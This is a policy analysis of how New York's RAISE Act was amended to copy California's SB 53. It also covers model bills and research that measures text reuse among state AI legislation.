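The table compares the June text with Hochul's opening proposal, as Lapowsky and Route Fifty described it, and with the final terms in the New York State Senate's text of the amendments.

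| Provision | Passed in June | Hochul's proposal in December | Final terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of unsafe models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
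| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the deadline starts | When the developer learns of an incident or has reason to believe one occurred | Only once an incident has definitely occurred | When the developer determines that an incident occurred or has reason to believe so |
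| Distilled models | Covered if computing costs exceed $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division receive reports | No new office reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

Distillation means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one to give it similar abilities at much lower cost. The rule in the June text would have covered models trained with too little computing power to count as frontier models. Its supporters had the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind, and one of Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul's office had "just let China off the hook."

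#### What the legislators won back

The 72-hour deadline, one-fifth as long as California's, was the most visible concession to the sponsors, but it is less useful than it appears because developers will have to report far fewer incidents than New York's legislature had wanted. Under the June text, a developer had to report a theft of model weights if it was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final act uses California's definition of an incident, under which a theft counts only if someone dies or is injured.

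The 72-hour rule in New York's law shares wording with SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. In both texts, the clock starts when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

Sponsors also obtained small changes to the rules on safety frameworks. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" subjects such as cybersecurity and risk thresholds, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's wording could help its attorney general argue that a vague framework breaks the law, though it is unclear how much weight a court would give the difference.

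The new office may matter more than either. Large developers must file statements with it naming their main owners and contacts, and they must pay its costs. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, which is trivial for companies this large. But the office can also write rules, and the act specifically lets it consider additional reporting and publication requirements, so New York can ask for more information than California does without another vote in the legislature. A rule banning dangerous releases would probably go beyond what the act authorizes.

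The June text let the attorney general seek both penalties and injunctions, which are court orders to stop a violation. The enforcement section of the final act mentions only penalties, a change that got little attention. With the release ban also gone, the act gives the state little power to stop a model's release, although other laws may still let it do so.

#### Two bills, three months apart

Hochul signed the June text into law unchanged on December 19. The National Law Review pointed out that the statute would keep the old compute-cost thresholds until lawmakers approved the promised amendments. Lawmakers introduced these on January 6, 2026, as A 9449 in the Assembly and S 8828 in the Senate. The second chamber passed them on March 11, and Hochul signed them on March 27, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026).

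The June text was due to take effect on March 19, the ninetieth day after it became law. New York therefore seems to have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, with penalties of up to $30 million, for eight days before the amendments repealed the ban. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year after SB 53.

### How each side described the result

Hochul explained her changes in an approval message, writing that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She presented the amendments as clarifications that would give developers standardized criteria for their safety frameworks.

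This criticism is fair for parts of the June text, because nobody could say in advance what "appropriate safeguards" were or when a risk became "unreasonable." The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* had objected that the bill gave the attorney general too much discretion to decide both. The California wording at least lists the ten subjects a framework must cover.

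But vagueness does not explain most of the other cuts. A $10 million penalty is as specific as a $1 million penalty, and a test based on computing costs is no vaguer than one based on revenue. The distillation rule had a precise dollar threshold. Hochul's remedy also created some uncertainty, since developers now have to wait for rules from a new office.

In a statement quoted by Government Technology, Hochul gave a reason that fits the changes better. She said the law built on California's framework, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states." The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) also welcomed the alignment as a step toward reducing "patchwork policy." In June, Bommasani and colleagues had advised states to work toward harmonized rules so that developers could comply more easily.

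The sponsors called the law a victory. Gounardes told reporters that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country," and Bores said the result proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety," according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) called the act a "new floor" and listed the ways it went beyond California's law.

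Critics noted that the law dropped the release ban, the compute-cost test and the distillation rule from the bill the legislature had passed, and cut its penalties by 90 percent. Berman and Oberfield concluded that the law does not go substantively further than SB 53. That is slightly too harsh, given the new office and its rulemaking power. They also credited Hochul with a clause that lets developers argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, but the June text already contained it.

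Gounardes's claim was defensible in December 2025, when the only other frontier AI law was California's SB 53. Even then, the claim had an exception, because SB 53 protects whistleblowers and the RAISE Act does not. The legislature had dropped that protection before Hochul was involved.

### Would the cuts have gone as deep without SB 53?

Hochul would probably have demanded changes even without SB 53. She often used chapter amendments, technology companies were lobbying hard against the bill, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 when no state had a frontier law to copy. Without SB 53, she might have negotiated milder cuts, but she might also have vetoed the bill.

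The best evidence that SB 53 shaped the final act is that some changes made the act stricter. The casualty threshold fell from at least 100 people to more than 50. Every frontier developer must now publish a transparency report, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes earlier versions did not require. The final act also dropped a rule that a harm caused by another person counted only if it was a reasonably foreseeable and "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The governor would have had little reason to make these changes if she were only removing what the industry disliked, but they make sense if her office took California's text as a package.

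When Hochul's office copied text from California's SB 53 into New York's law, it also brought in compromises that California's legislators had made for their own reasons. One is a clause that excludes thefts of model weights unless someone is hurt, which dates from SB 53's amendments of September 5, in the last days of California's session.

Lapowsky's sources added that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked. They said that in negotiations the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's. That also suggests copying, though the sources are anonymous and disliked the proposal. In public, the group's president argued for following California, saying that two large states with similar rules would in effect create a national standard.

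The long delay after passage made this possible. In June 2025, California's SB 53 was still mostly a whistleblower bill. If Hochul had had to decide within ten days of the legislature's vote, she would have had no California law to propose and no common benchmark to appeal to.

SB 53 may also have helped the RAISE Act survive. It gave Hochul a text that another Democratic governor had already signed and that large developers would have to follow anyway, and it gave legislators a base to add to. Newsom had no comparable text in 2024. He also could not sign a bill and then rewrite it through a chapter amendment, so comparing the two governors cannot separate the effect of precedent from that of procedure.

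SB 53's influence probably differed by provision. The release ban would have been at risk even without SB 53, because it relied on an undefined standard of unreasonable risk and Newsom had already vetoed a bill with a similar ban. Hochul would probably have reduced the penalties too, though perhaps not to California's exact figure for a first violation. The compute-cost test was the most likely to survive without SB 53. Hochul raised no objection to it in her approval message, and the main argument for replacing it with a $500 million revenue test was that California had one.

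## Earlier statutes and model bills as source text

Governor Hochul's office replaced the RAISE Act's text with that of California's SB 53. SB 53 was a **template**, an existing text from which a later bill takes its structure or wording. Hochul could also argue for the wording by pointing out that California had already enacted it. This influence of one state's enacted law on another state's bill is called **political precedent**.

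Political precedent is much weaker than precedent in court. A New York trial judge has to follow the state's highest court on a point of law, and an appeals court can reverse a judge who doesn't. New York's legislators were free to copy, change or ignore California's SB 53, and no court could strike down their law merely for differing from it.

A state can use an earlier law as a precedent, a template, or both. A governor can cite another state's law for reassurance while signing a bill with quite different wording. A legislator can also copy a bill that no state has passed, though such a bill offers little reassurance. A **model bill** is written for introduction in several states, usually by an advocacy group, an industry body or a group of legislators. It sets no political precedent until a state enacts it.

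Two bills can be similar without either having influenced the other, because their drafters may have had the same idea independently or used a common source. SB 53 and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act both set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but SB 1047 had used that figure in 2024, and President Biden's executive order on AI had used it in 2023. Odd details are better evidence of copying. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, lists "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits AI could bring to New Yorkers. The same phrase appears in SB 53, a bill from California, where wildfires are a bigger problem than in New York.

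### Four kinds of source text

**Enacted laws.** SB 53 is the main enacted source for frontier bills, but states don't always copy a law that another state has passed. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to MultiState's *California Writes the Playbook for AI Regulation* (2025), similar laws seemed about to spread in late 2024. By October 2025 no other state had followed Colorado, and Colorado had delayed its own law.

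Legislators in other states reused some of Colorado's vocabulary. Gluck and colleagues found its focus on "high-risk" systems and "consequential decisions" in 2025 laws from Utah and Montana, and a similar structure in laws on government use of AI in Arkansas, Kentucky and Texas.

SB 1047 became a starting point for other bills despite Newsom's veto. Gluck and colleagues describe California's and New York's 2025 frontier bills as narrower versions of it, and they found similar bills in Rhode Island, Michigan and Illinois.

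Washington's Senate passed a broad data privacy bill several times from 2019 onward, but the House never agreed, largely because of disputes between the chambers over enforcement and whether individuals could sue. Virginia's legislators based their own law, enacted in March 2021, on the Washington text, and several other states then followed Virginia. California had enacted the first broad state privacy law in 2018, but most later states preferred the Washington and Virginia approach.

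The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organization of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, offers a model Right to Compute Act, which would limit government restrictions on AI.

SB 53 drew on both expert recommendations and company practice. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), says that Newsom's expert group "recommended sound principles," and several of the bill's opening findings closely resemble those principles. Another finding notes that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently enough. The bill's central duty made this practice a legal requirement.

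### Why drafters copy

The simplest reason to borrow text from earlier statutes and model bills is to save work. A frontier bill needs a definition of the models it covers, a list of duties, a reporting procedure and rules for protecting trade secrets, and many legislators have almost nobody to help them write these. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2014) quotes an Oregon representative whose staff were his wife, working half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week between sessions. It also cites a 2002 count by two environmental groups, which found that 41 states had only part-time legislators and that 33 of those states gave them no paid staff.

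Limited legislative staffing explains borrowing in a state like Utah better than it explains borrowing in the laws enacted so far. California, New York and Illinois have comparatively well-staffed legislatures, and in New York the governor's office proposed the copying. Still, even a large legislative staff may include few people who know how companies train and test frontier models.

Copying also gives drafters definitions that other people have already argued over. They can see which clauses companies opposed in California and what the legislature settled on. But negotiation only partly tests a definition. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so when Hochul's office copied it in December 2025, no court had interpreted its definitions and no company had been required to comply with them.

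Another reason to reuse earlier text is the "patchwork" objection that companies can't reasonably comply with 50 different state laws. If states use the same definitions and require the same framework, a developer can write one document for all of them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the three state laws amount to "essentially a national framework," but Levi and colleagues described the same Illinois law as adding to an "emerging patchwork."

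Crowell & Moring's description seems more accurate for frontier laws. A company that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and the audit that only Illinois requires doesn't conflict with the other laws. Each new state can add costs, as Levi and colleagues imply, but a developer can apparently meet each state's main duties without breaking another state's law.

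Copied text also gives a governor political cover, as SB 53 did for Hochul. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, suggest that Hochul moved toward SB 53 because it seemed less likely to provoke the industry. They add that SB 53 became less of a federal target. A leaked draft of President Trump's executive order against state AI laws had named it as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order did not mention it.

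Governors who sign early laws often want other governments to copy those laws. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation," according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

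Some observers expected copying to spread quickly. In February, the Bloomberg Government opinion article *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) predicted that many states would adopt the California and New York frameworks "wholesale." Its writers worked for Trustible, an AI governance company with a commercial interest in the subject. Eight months later, a comparison of frontier laws by the think tank AEI, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), covered three states: California, New York and Illinois.

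### Which parts of SB 53 other states kept

New York kept most of California's opening findings. Its act has ten, and each corresponds to one of SB 53's sixteen, often with only a word or two changed. "Climate science," for example, became "climate modeling." New York left out six of California's findings:

- two that mentioned the California experts or their report
- two about smaller companies, including the warning that their models might one day need regulation too
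- one about whistleblower protections
- one about balancing AI's benefits against its risks

SB 53 and New York's act define catastrophic risk, critical safety incident, frontier model and large frontier developer almost identically. Their lists of the ten subjects that a safety framework must cover are also almost identical and follow the same order. Phillips-Robins and Singer write that New York's act "directly copies the text" of SB 53 in many cases, and they welcome the result. Singer was a lead writer of the California expert report, so he is not a neutral observer, but a comparison of the two statutes supports the description.

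States changed the borrowed text more where it had to fit their own agencies and existing laws. Davis Wright Tremaine found that Illinois closely followed the definitions, thresholds and structure of both earlier laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as modeled on them "in significant part."

| Part of SB 53 | New York | Illinois |
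|---|---|---|
| Definitions and thresholds | Almost identical | Very similar |
| Safety framework | Same ten subjects, with more detail required | Large developers must write and publish one |
| Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
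| Whistleblower protections | None in the act | Its own protections and confidential reporting channels |

The whistleblower rules were harder to copy because they depend on other California laws. SB 53 puts them in the state's Labor Code, where they refer to an existing whistleblower statute, a state hotline and California court procedures. Another state's drafters would have to replace these references or decide that their state's employment law was sufficient, as Assembly Member Bores's office did in New York.

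SB 53 defines a critical safety incident twice, and New York copied only the narrower definition, under which a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The broader definition is in the whistleblower chapter, which New York left out, and it also covers thefts that lead only to property damage.

New York's drafters also made smaller changes. SB 53 begins planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The RAISE Act has no equivalent, but it exempts Empire AI, New York's public computing consortium, and academic research at accredited colleges in the state. It also includes a clause, absent from SB 53, that limits it to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The drafters may have added this clause to help defend the act against a claim that the state was regulating business elsewhere.

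A state can improve a clause that it copies from an earlier statute. New York kept the option in California's SB 53 of reporting incidents under an approved federal standard, but closed a gap by requiring the developer to send the state copies of its federal reports at the same time.

Illinois also seems to have broadened SB 53's preemption provision, which overrides city and county rules only if they concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine lists preemption of local AI regulation among the Illinois law's distinctive features.

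### What copying costs

New York's act copied other compromises from California's bill besides the clause on stolen model weights. In September 2025, California's legislature also exempted false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. Legislative staff listed this exemption among the ways the bill had become narrower, along with the confidential treatment of risks from internal model use. New York's act includes both changes.

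These compromises may be sensible, because a developer's honest estimate of a poorly understood risk can be wrong, and a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker. But legislators who receive these clauses as part of a package have less reason to ask whether their own state needs them.

Omissions also spread when states copy earlier statutes. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither California's law nor New York's explains how officials should analyze incident reports or the summaries of internal risk assessments. New York copied this gap along with the statute, though its new office could fill it.

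Copying can also introduce mistakes, and the RAISE Act seems to contain one. SB 53 puts the duty to send summaries of internal-use risks in its transparency section. New York's drafters moved that duty to the reporting section, but the clause that exempts these summaries from public-records requests still refers to the transparency section. A judge would probably read the clause as the legislature intended, so the practical risk is small.

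Shared thresholds may cause more problems in the long run. If 10^26 operations becomes a poor measure of which models are dangerous, several states will have the same outdated definition. The California and New York legislatures would each have to update their own threshold. Lawmakers may hesitate to fix a bad definition because the laws would no longer match if only one state acted.

### Who writes model bills on AI

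Safety groups have mostly influenced frontier legislation by working on particular bills, as Encode and the Secure AI Project did with SB 53. They don't necessarily need a separate model bill, because an enacted law they helped write can serve as one. They can also tell a sponsor in another state why a clause is there and who objected to it, which is hard to learn from the statute.

Broad industry associations have reason to be more cautious about writing their own proposals. Hertel-Fernandez cites earlier research that found they often settle on vague positions to avoid offending any member. This fits the fight over SB 53, where trade groups sought amendments to Senator Wiener's text. Members can also agree more easily that a $10 million penalty is too high than on a complete safety law.

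ALEC, which conservative activists founded in 1973, avoids much of this difficulty by dividing its work among specialized task forces. When Hertel-Fernandez studied it, it reported having about 2,000 legislators as members, roughly a third of the national total, and several hundred companies. Legislators paid $50 a year and companies paid $7,000 to $25,000. Legislators and company representatives draft a model bill in a task force, the board approves it, and members introduce it in their own states. ALEC says legislators have the final say, but the New York Times found that corporate members had sometimes blocked drafts that most of the legislators supported.

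ALEC's work on AI includes the **right to compute**, the idea that people should be able to acquire and use computing technology without unnecessary government restriction. Such bills began in Montana, which enacted SB 212 in 2025. Gluck and colleagues report that the law generally prevents the state from restricting the development or use of AI without a "compelling government interest." It also requires a risk management policy for AI in critical infrastructure, though a plan prepared under federal rules satisfies this requirement. Although SB 212 was written largely to restrain regulation, it is one of the laws that borrowed vocabulary from Colorado's law regulating AI.

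A right-to-compute statute would not necessarily stop a state from passing a frontier safety law later. One legislature generally can't bind the next by ordinary statute, and there is a strong case that preventing mass casualties is a compelling interest. Still, opponents could argue that a safety bill violates a principle the state has already accepted.

Legislators also develop common texts without going through an outside group like ALEC. Connecticut senator James Maroney led a working group of lawmakers from dozens of states, which the Future of Privacy Forum helped convene. Its members shared ideas and definitions for AI bills, mainly on high-risk systems rather than catastrophic risk. Colorado's 2024 law and Maroney's unsuccessful Connecticut bill came out of this effort.

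### Research on model legislation

The largest journalistic study of model bills is "Copy, Paste, Legislate," which USA TODAY, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published in 2019. Over two years, reporters used an algorithm to compare known model bills with nearly 1 million bills from all 50 states and Congress. They found at least 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from model bills. More than 2,100 of these became law. The algorithm matched text, so it missed bills that used an idea in different words.

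Many sponsors did not know where the text of their bills came from. The reporters interviewed more than 50 of them, and about half knew they had sponsored model legislation. Another 20 either didn't know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, had signed on to 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator in the database, though he was the main sponsor of only one. He said colleagues had asked for his support in short memos that left out the bill's text and author.

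The investigation shows that copying is common, but not that it is bad. Some of the copied bills made it easier for members of the military to vote or raised penalties for human trafficking. An attorney at a gun-control group told the reporters, "This is how all laws are written." Her view is more convincing when the source is public, as it was for SB 53. In several states, lawmakers heard an expert support a bill on asbestos lawsuits without learning that he belonged to ALEC, which had written it.

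The reporters also described a strategy much like the one Newsom and Pritzker have in mind. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative group, promoted "Right to Try" bills, which let terminally ill patients seek experimental drugs. It got them passed in 41 states, partly to pressure Congress, which passed its own version in 2018. Three frontier AI laws are far fewer than 41, though California and New York matter more to AI companies than most states do.

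In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin studied a single business lobbying group over a longer period. They gathered nearly 1,000 of its leaked proposals and trained a text classifier to find state bills with the same concepts or specific language. They estimated that between 1995 and 2013 legislators introduced 10,370 bills derived from the proposals and enacted 1,573. That is about 15 enacted bills for every 100 introduced, compared with about 21 in the newspaper investigation. Neither ratio shows whether copying helps a bill pass, because that would require comparing copied bills with similar bills that were not copied.

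In an earlier study, Hertel-Fernandez examined which legislators use model bills. He combined an internal ALEC scorecard, which listed 231 enactments in 1995, with a survey of state legislators and data on legislative resources. The median state had enacted three ALEC bills. His statistical model predicted about 14 in the state where legislators spent the least time on policy compared with campaigning and constituent work, and about two in the state where they spent the most. Conservative states also enacted more ALEC bills.

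He then examined 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. Just over half had introduced or sponsored at least one ALEC bill in 1995, including about 36 percent of non-Republicans. The model predicted that ALEC bills would make up 35 percent of the most conservative legislator's sponsored bills if that legislator held no committee leadership posts, but only 10 percent with three or more. Among the most liberal legislators, leadership posts made no clear difference. A shortage of help therefore seems to matter most when a legislator already likes what the outside group offers.

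The study has several limits. It relies on a scorecard that ALEC compiled itself, although ALEC made it for internal use and Hertel-Fernandez matched nearly all of its claims to real legislation in the ten states he checked. He had data for only one year and no comparable liberal group to study. He acknowledged that his statistics could not prove that more staff would have led legislators to pass fewer ALEC bills.

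Hertel-Fernandez's findings apply only partly to frontier AI. In 1995 California's legislators introduced 41 ALEC bills and New York's introduced 37, but both states were near the bottom in the number they enacted. Thirty years later, the same two states enacted the first frontier laws, and New York copied much of its text from California's. New York's copying is therefore hard to attribute to a lack of staff, but it fits well with Hochul's wish for a common standard with California. The theory may explain copying better in small, part-time legislatures, but a safety group there would also need legislators who already want to regulate AI developers. It would need to know them personally too, since Hertel-Fernandez told the 2019 reporters that ALEC's success depends on relationships it starts building when legislators are first elected.

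## How much state AI bills copy from one another

Researchers who compared hundreds of state AI bills found that legislators often refile their own state's old bills but seldom take much text from another state's. What they do take is mostly definitions. The few frontier laws are unusual in being nearly identical. New York's final RAISE Act repeats long passages of California's SB 53, and Illinois stayed close to both.

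### Measuring text reuse

Researchers call wording shared by two bills text reuse. A simple way to measure it has four steps.

1. Cut each text into overlapping sequences of a few words.
2. Count the sequences that appear in both texts, and divide by the number of distinct sequences in the two texts together.
3. Discard standard legal phrases, such as "be it enacted by," which appear in bills on every subject.
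4. Check the dates of the texts, and who sponsored them, to work out who copied whom.

Take two invented clauses:

- "A frontier developer shall report each critical safety incident within fifteen days."
- "A frontier developer shall report each critical safety incident within seventy-two hours."

Each clause has 12 words, counting "seventy-two" as one, and therefore ten three-word sequences, starting with "a frontier developer" and "frontier developer shall." The clauses share eight sequences, and each has two of its own, which makes 12 distinct sequences. The similarity is 8 divided by 12, or 0.67. By this measure the clauses are very similar, although one gives the developer five times as long to report as the other.

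The measure can also give a low score to clauses that mean nearly the same thing. A third drafter might write, "Within fifteen days of serious incidents, frontier developers must notify the state." This is much the same duty as in the first clause, but the two share only "within fifteen days," one sequence out of 19, so their similarity is 0.05. Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* that drafters often paraphrase and reorder text, which existing methods miss. They trained language models to recognize such pairs, using both human-labeled and artificial examples.

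Wording and substance therefore need separate comparisons. A text-similarity score can be used to find pairs of bills worth reading, but someone then has to read them and record who must do what, by when, and the penalty for not complying.

#### Larger comparisons

Comparing every bill with every other takes a lot of computing. The 2019 newspaper investigation of model bills needed the equivalent of 150 computers running for several months, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Copy, Paste, Legislate*. The reporters scored each match on a 100-point scale, using the longest string of words the two texts shared and the number of shared strings of at least five and at least ten words. The newspapers counted a bill as copied only if it scored 80 or more, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

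Political scientists who study copying between bills usually discard pairs that are unlikely to share text before comparing the rest closely. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) examines how text from failed bills in Congress ends up in successful ones. It compares only bills with at least five different ten-word sequences in common.

*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) adapted the same approach to state legislatures, using an algorithm that biologists developed to match genetic sequences. The algorithm finds the best-matching stretch of two texts, adding points for each matching word and subtracting points for mismatches and gaps. In the invented example, the best match would cover the first ten words and stop just before the deadline, so the score would not reflect the only difference that matters.

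To give standard legal phrases less weight, Linder and colleagues compared each matching passage with 1,000 randomly chosen matches and multiplied its score by one minus its average similarity to them. A passage with a raw score of 100 would keep 90 points if its average similarity was 0.1, but only 30 if it was 0.7. This avoids having to classify each phrase as boilerplate or policy, since many are a bit of both.

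The researchers used the method to compare each of about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015 with the 500 bills most like it. Of roughly 225 million pairs, about 1.3 million, or 0.6 percent, scored above 100. A New Jersey bill and a Georgia bill, for example, scored 110 because they shared most of one long sentence about taking a tax credit in installments. Only about one pair in 5,000 scored above 1,000. Heavy overlap must be even rarer among all possible pairs, because the researchers compared each bill only with its closest matches.

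Linder and colleagues also tested their scores against lists of related bills from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Pairs of bills with high scores were very likely to be on the same list, but most pairs on the same list had low scores. So a high score is good evidence that two bills propose similar policies, but a low score is only weak evidence that their policies differ.

#### Who copied whom

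None of these scores shows the direction of copying. Dates help, but a bill's introduction date can mislead. Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, but most of the text that New York later copied was added to the bill only in July and September. A researcher has to date each version of a bill and then find out who wrote it. Even that may not be enough if one drafter saw another's unpublished draft.

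### What text comparisons of AI bills found

The most direct evidence comes from a Georgia Tech dissertation, Kim's *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (2025). It analyzes the full text of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and finds four patterns of similarity:

- **Reintroduction.** Legislators file a bill again in their own state in a later session.
- **Duplication.** Legislators file matching bills in the same session, which Kim regards as largely symbolic.
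- **Shared rhetoric.** Bills in different states describe AI in similar language.
- **Reuse across states and sessions.** A later bill takes text from another state's earlier bill. Kim found only limited reuse of this kind and took it as a sign that states borrow cautiously or selectively.

Only the last pattern resembles what New York did with SB 53. Kim concludes that similarity often comes from legislative routine and signaling more than from policies spreading between states. Some of the duplication may be procedural rather than symbolic, since sponsors commonly file the same bill in both chambers. New York's amendments to the RAISE Act, for example, had separate Assembly and Senate bill numbers.

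A conference paper from April 2026, *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, also covers more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025. It found that copying across states was rare and mostly confined to definitions, while repetition within a state was common. The paper is probably not independent of the dissertation, because the two match in sample size, period and subject, and Kim's CV lists a draft manuscript on the textual alignment of state AI bills. It is safer to count them as one study.

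The sample also ends just before the most obvious copying among the frontier laws, so the finding that copying is rare doesn't account for the best-known example. New York lawmakers introduced the amendments containing California's text on January 6, 2026.

#### The ACLU and Brown University study

In January 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility released a larger study, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025). Its dataset contains 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions that legislators introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 240 of them in Congress and the rest in the states and Washington, D.C.

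The researchers compared these bills with three model bills. These came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, ALEC, and reportedly Workday, a large human resources company. They called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a close match in it. Two sentences were a close match if they were at least 80 percent similar, based on the insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. The researchers ignored sentences shorter than ten words.

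| Model bill | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills (1.4 percent) were highly similar to any of the three, and five of those 25 were in Congress.

Pham and colleagues searched for text from only three models, none of them written mainly for frontier developers, and did not compare all the state bills with one another. Their low figure therefore does not measure the share of AI bills that copy from any source. They also shortened the longest bills, about 14 percent of the sample, to the passages around AI-related keywords. This removed about three-quarters of the text on average, so they could have missed copied sections in the parts they cut.

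The choice of threshold also affected the result. The Record, a news site, had earlier identified six state bills resembling Workday's model. Pham and colleagues' threshold excluded one of these, from Connecticut, and included an Oklahoma bill that The Record had not listed.

The study is most useful for showing how hard it is to tell whether bills copied model legislation or the reverse. The Record published Workday's text in March 2024, but three of the similar bills date from 2023. Pham and colleagues say that Workday may have shared its text privately before then, or that the bills may have influenced Workday's text. Similarly, the Lawyers' Committee released its model bill in December 2023, but four matching bills date from that year. Unless legislators introduced all four in December, some of the model's text either circulated before its release or came from the bills.

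The direction of copying is clear in one case. The AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a congressional bill, was based on the Lawyers' Committee's model text and follows it almost sentence by sentence. The software comparison also showed that the bill's drafters had left out the model text's entire title on data security, an omission that is easy to overlook when reading two long texts side by side. In this case, the software was better at finding a difference in substance than the invented example might suggest.

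### Why bills can look alike without copying

*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, Brookings, 2026) compared states' characteristics rather than the text of their bills. It grouped 385 AI bills into those protecting individuals, those promoting trustworthy information, and those setting up broader AI governance. It then looked for combinations of conditions, such as an older population, high income or a Democratic governor, shared by states with many bills or by states with few.

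States that combined a Democratic-leaning electorate with a relatively young population tended to have many AI bills, as did high-income states with a Democratic governor. California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington fit both descriptions.

Similar conditions might have led California, New York and Illinois to regulate frontier developers at around the same time even if none had looked at the others' laws, but they can't explain identical sentences in those laws. The conditions clearly aren't enough to produce a law on their own, since Maryland, New Jersey and Washington share them and have no comparable frontier law.

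The study describes its 385 bills as dating from January 2023 through October 2025 in one place and from the 2025 session in another. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports more than 1,200 bills for 2025 alone, so the study must have missed many bills or used a much narrower definition. Its method finds patterns among states but doesn't test whether one state influenced another.

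Another problem with counting bills is that many of them regulate nothing. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, searched about 1.45 million state bills and identified 3,124 that were clearly about AI. A language model classified each one, and people checked its work. The researchers found that 61.7 percent of the bills were regulatory, about a quarter were purely procedural (creating task forces, studies or reports), and the remaining eighth or so promoted AI.

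Procedural bills can make copying look more important than it is. Two bills creating AI task forces may share long passages on who appoints the members and when they must report, although neither requires anything of an AI company. In Pham and colleagues' sample, roughly 30 percent of bills dealt with task forces. A text comparison that mixes task force bills with regulatory bills could find a lot of reuse even if very little regulation had spread between states.

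Langehennig and Roney's categories help with this, though giving each bill one label hides some of its contents. SB 53 is plainly regulatory, but it also starts planning for a public computing cluster, which would count as promotion on its own. The categories also don't measure strictness. SB 1047 and SB 53 would presumably both count as regulatory, though their requirements differed greatly.

### Why the frontier laws are different

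Copying could be rare among AI bills overall but heavy among frontier laws, because frontier laws are a small share of the total. A sample of 600 bills contains 179,700 possible pairs. If 2.9 percent of the bills were about frontier models, the share that Gluck and colleagues found in 2025, the sample would include about 17 of them, which form 136 pairs. Even if all 17 were near copies of one another, they would account for less than 0.1 percent of the pairs and would hardly change an average over the whole sample.

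Drafters of frontier AI bills also have few texts to borrow from. When Governor Hochul's office rewrote the RAISE Act in December 2025, SB 53 was the only enacted law of its kind. By contrast, someone writing a deepfake bill that year could borrow from dozens of states, so several families of similar bills could develop at once. Few people had experience writing frontier AI laws, and many of them had worked on the same bills.

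States can copy each other's definitions of a frontier model with almost no editing, because the same companies offer the same models in every state. Copied text in a bill on AI in hospitals needs much more editing, since it has to fit each state's insurance rules, medical licensing and privacy law.

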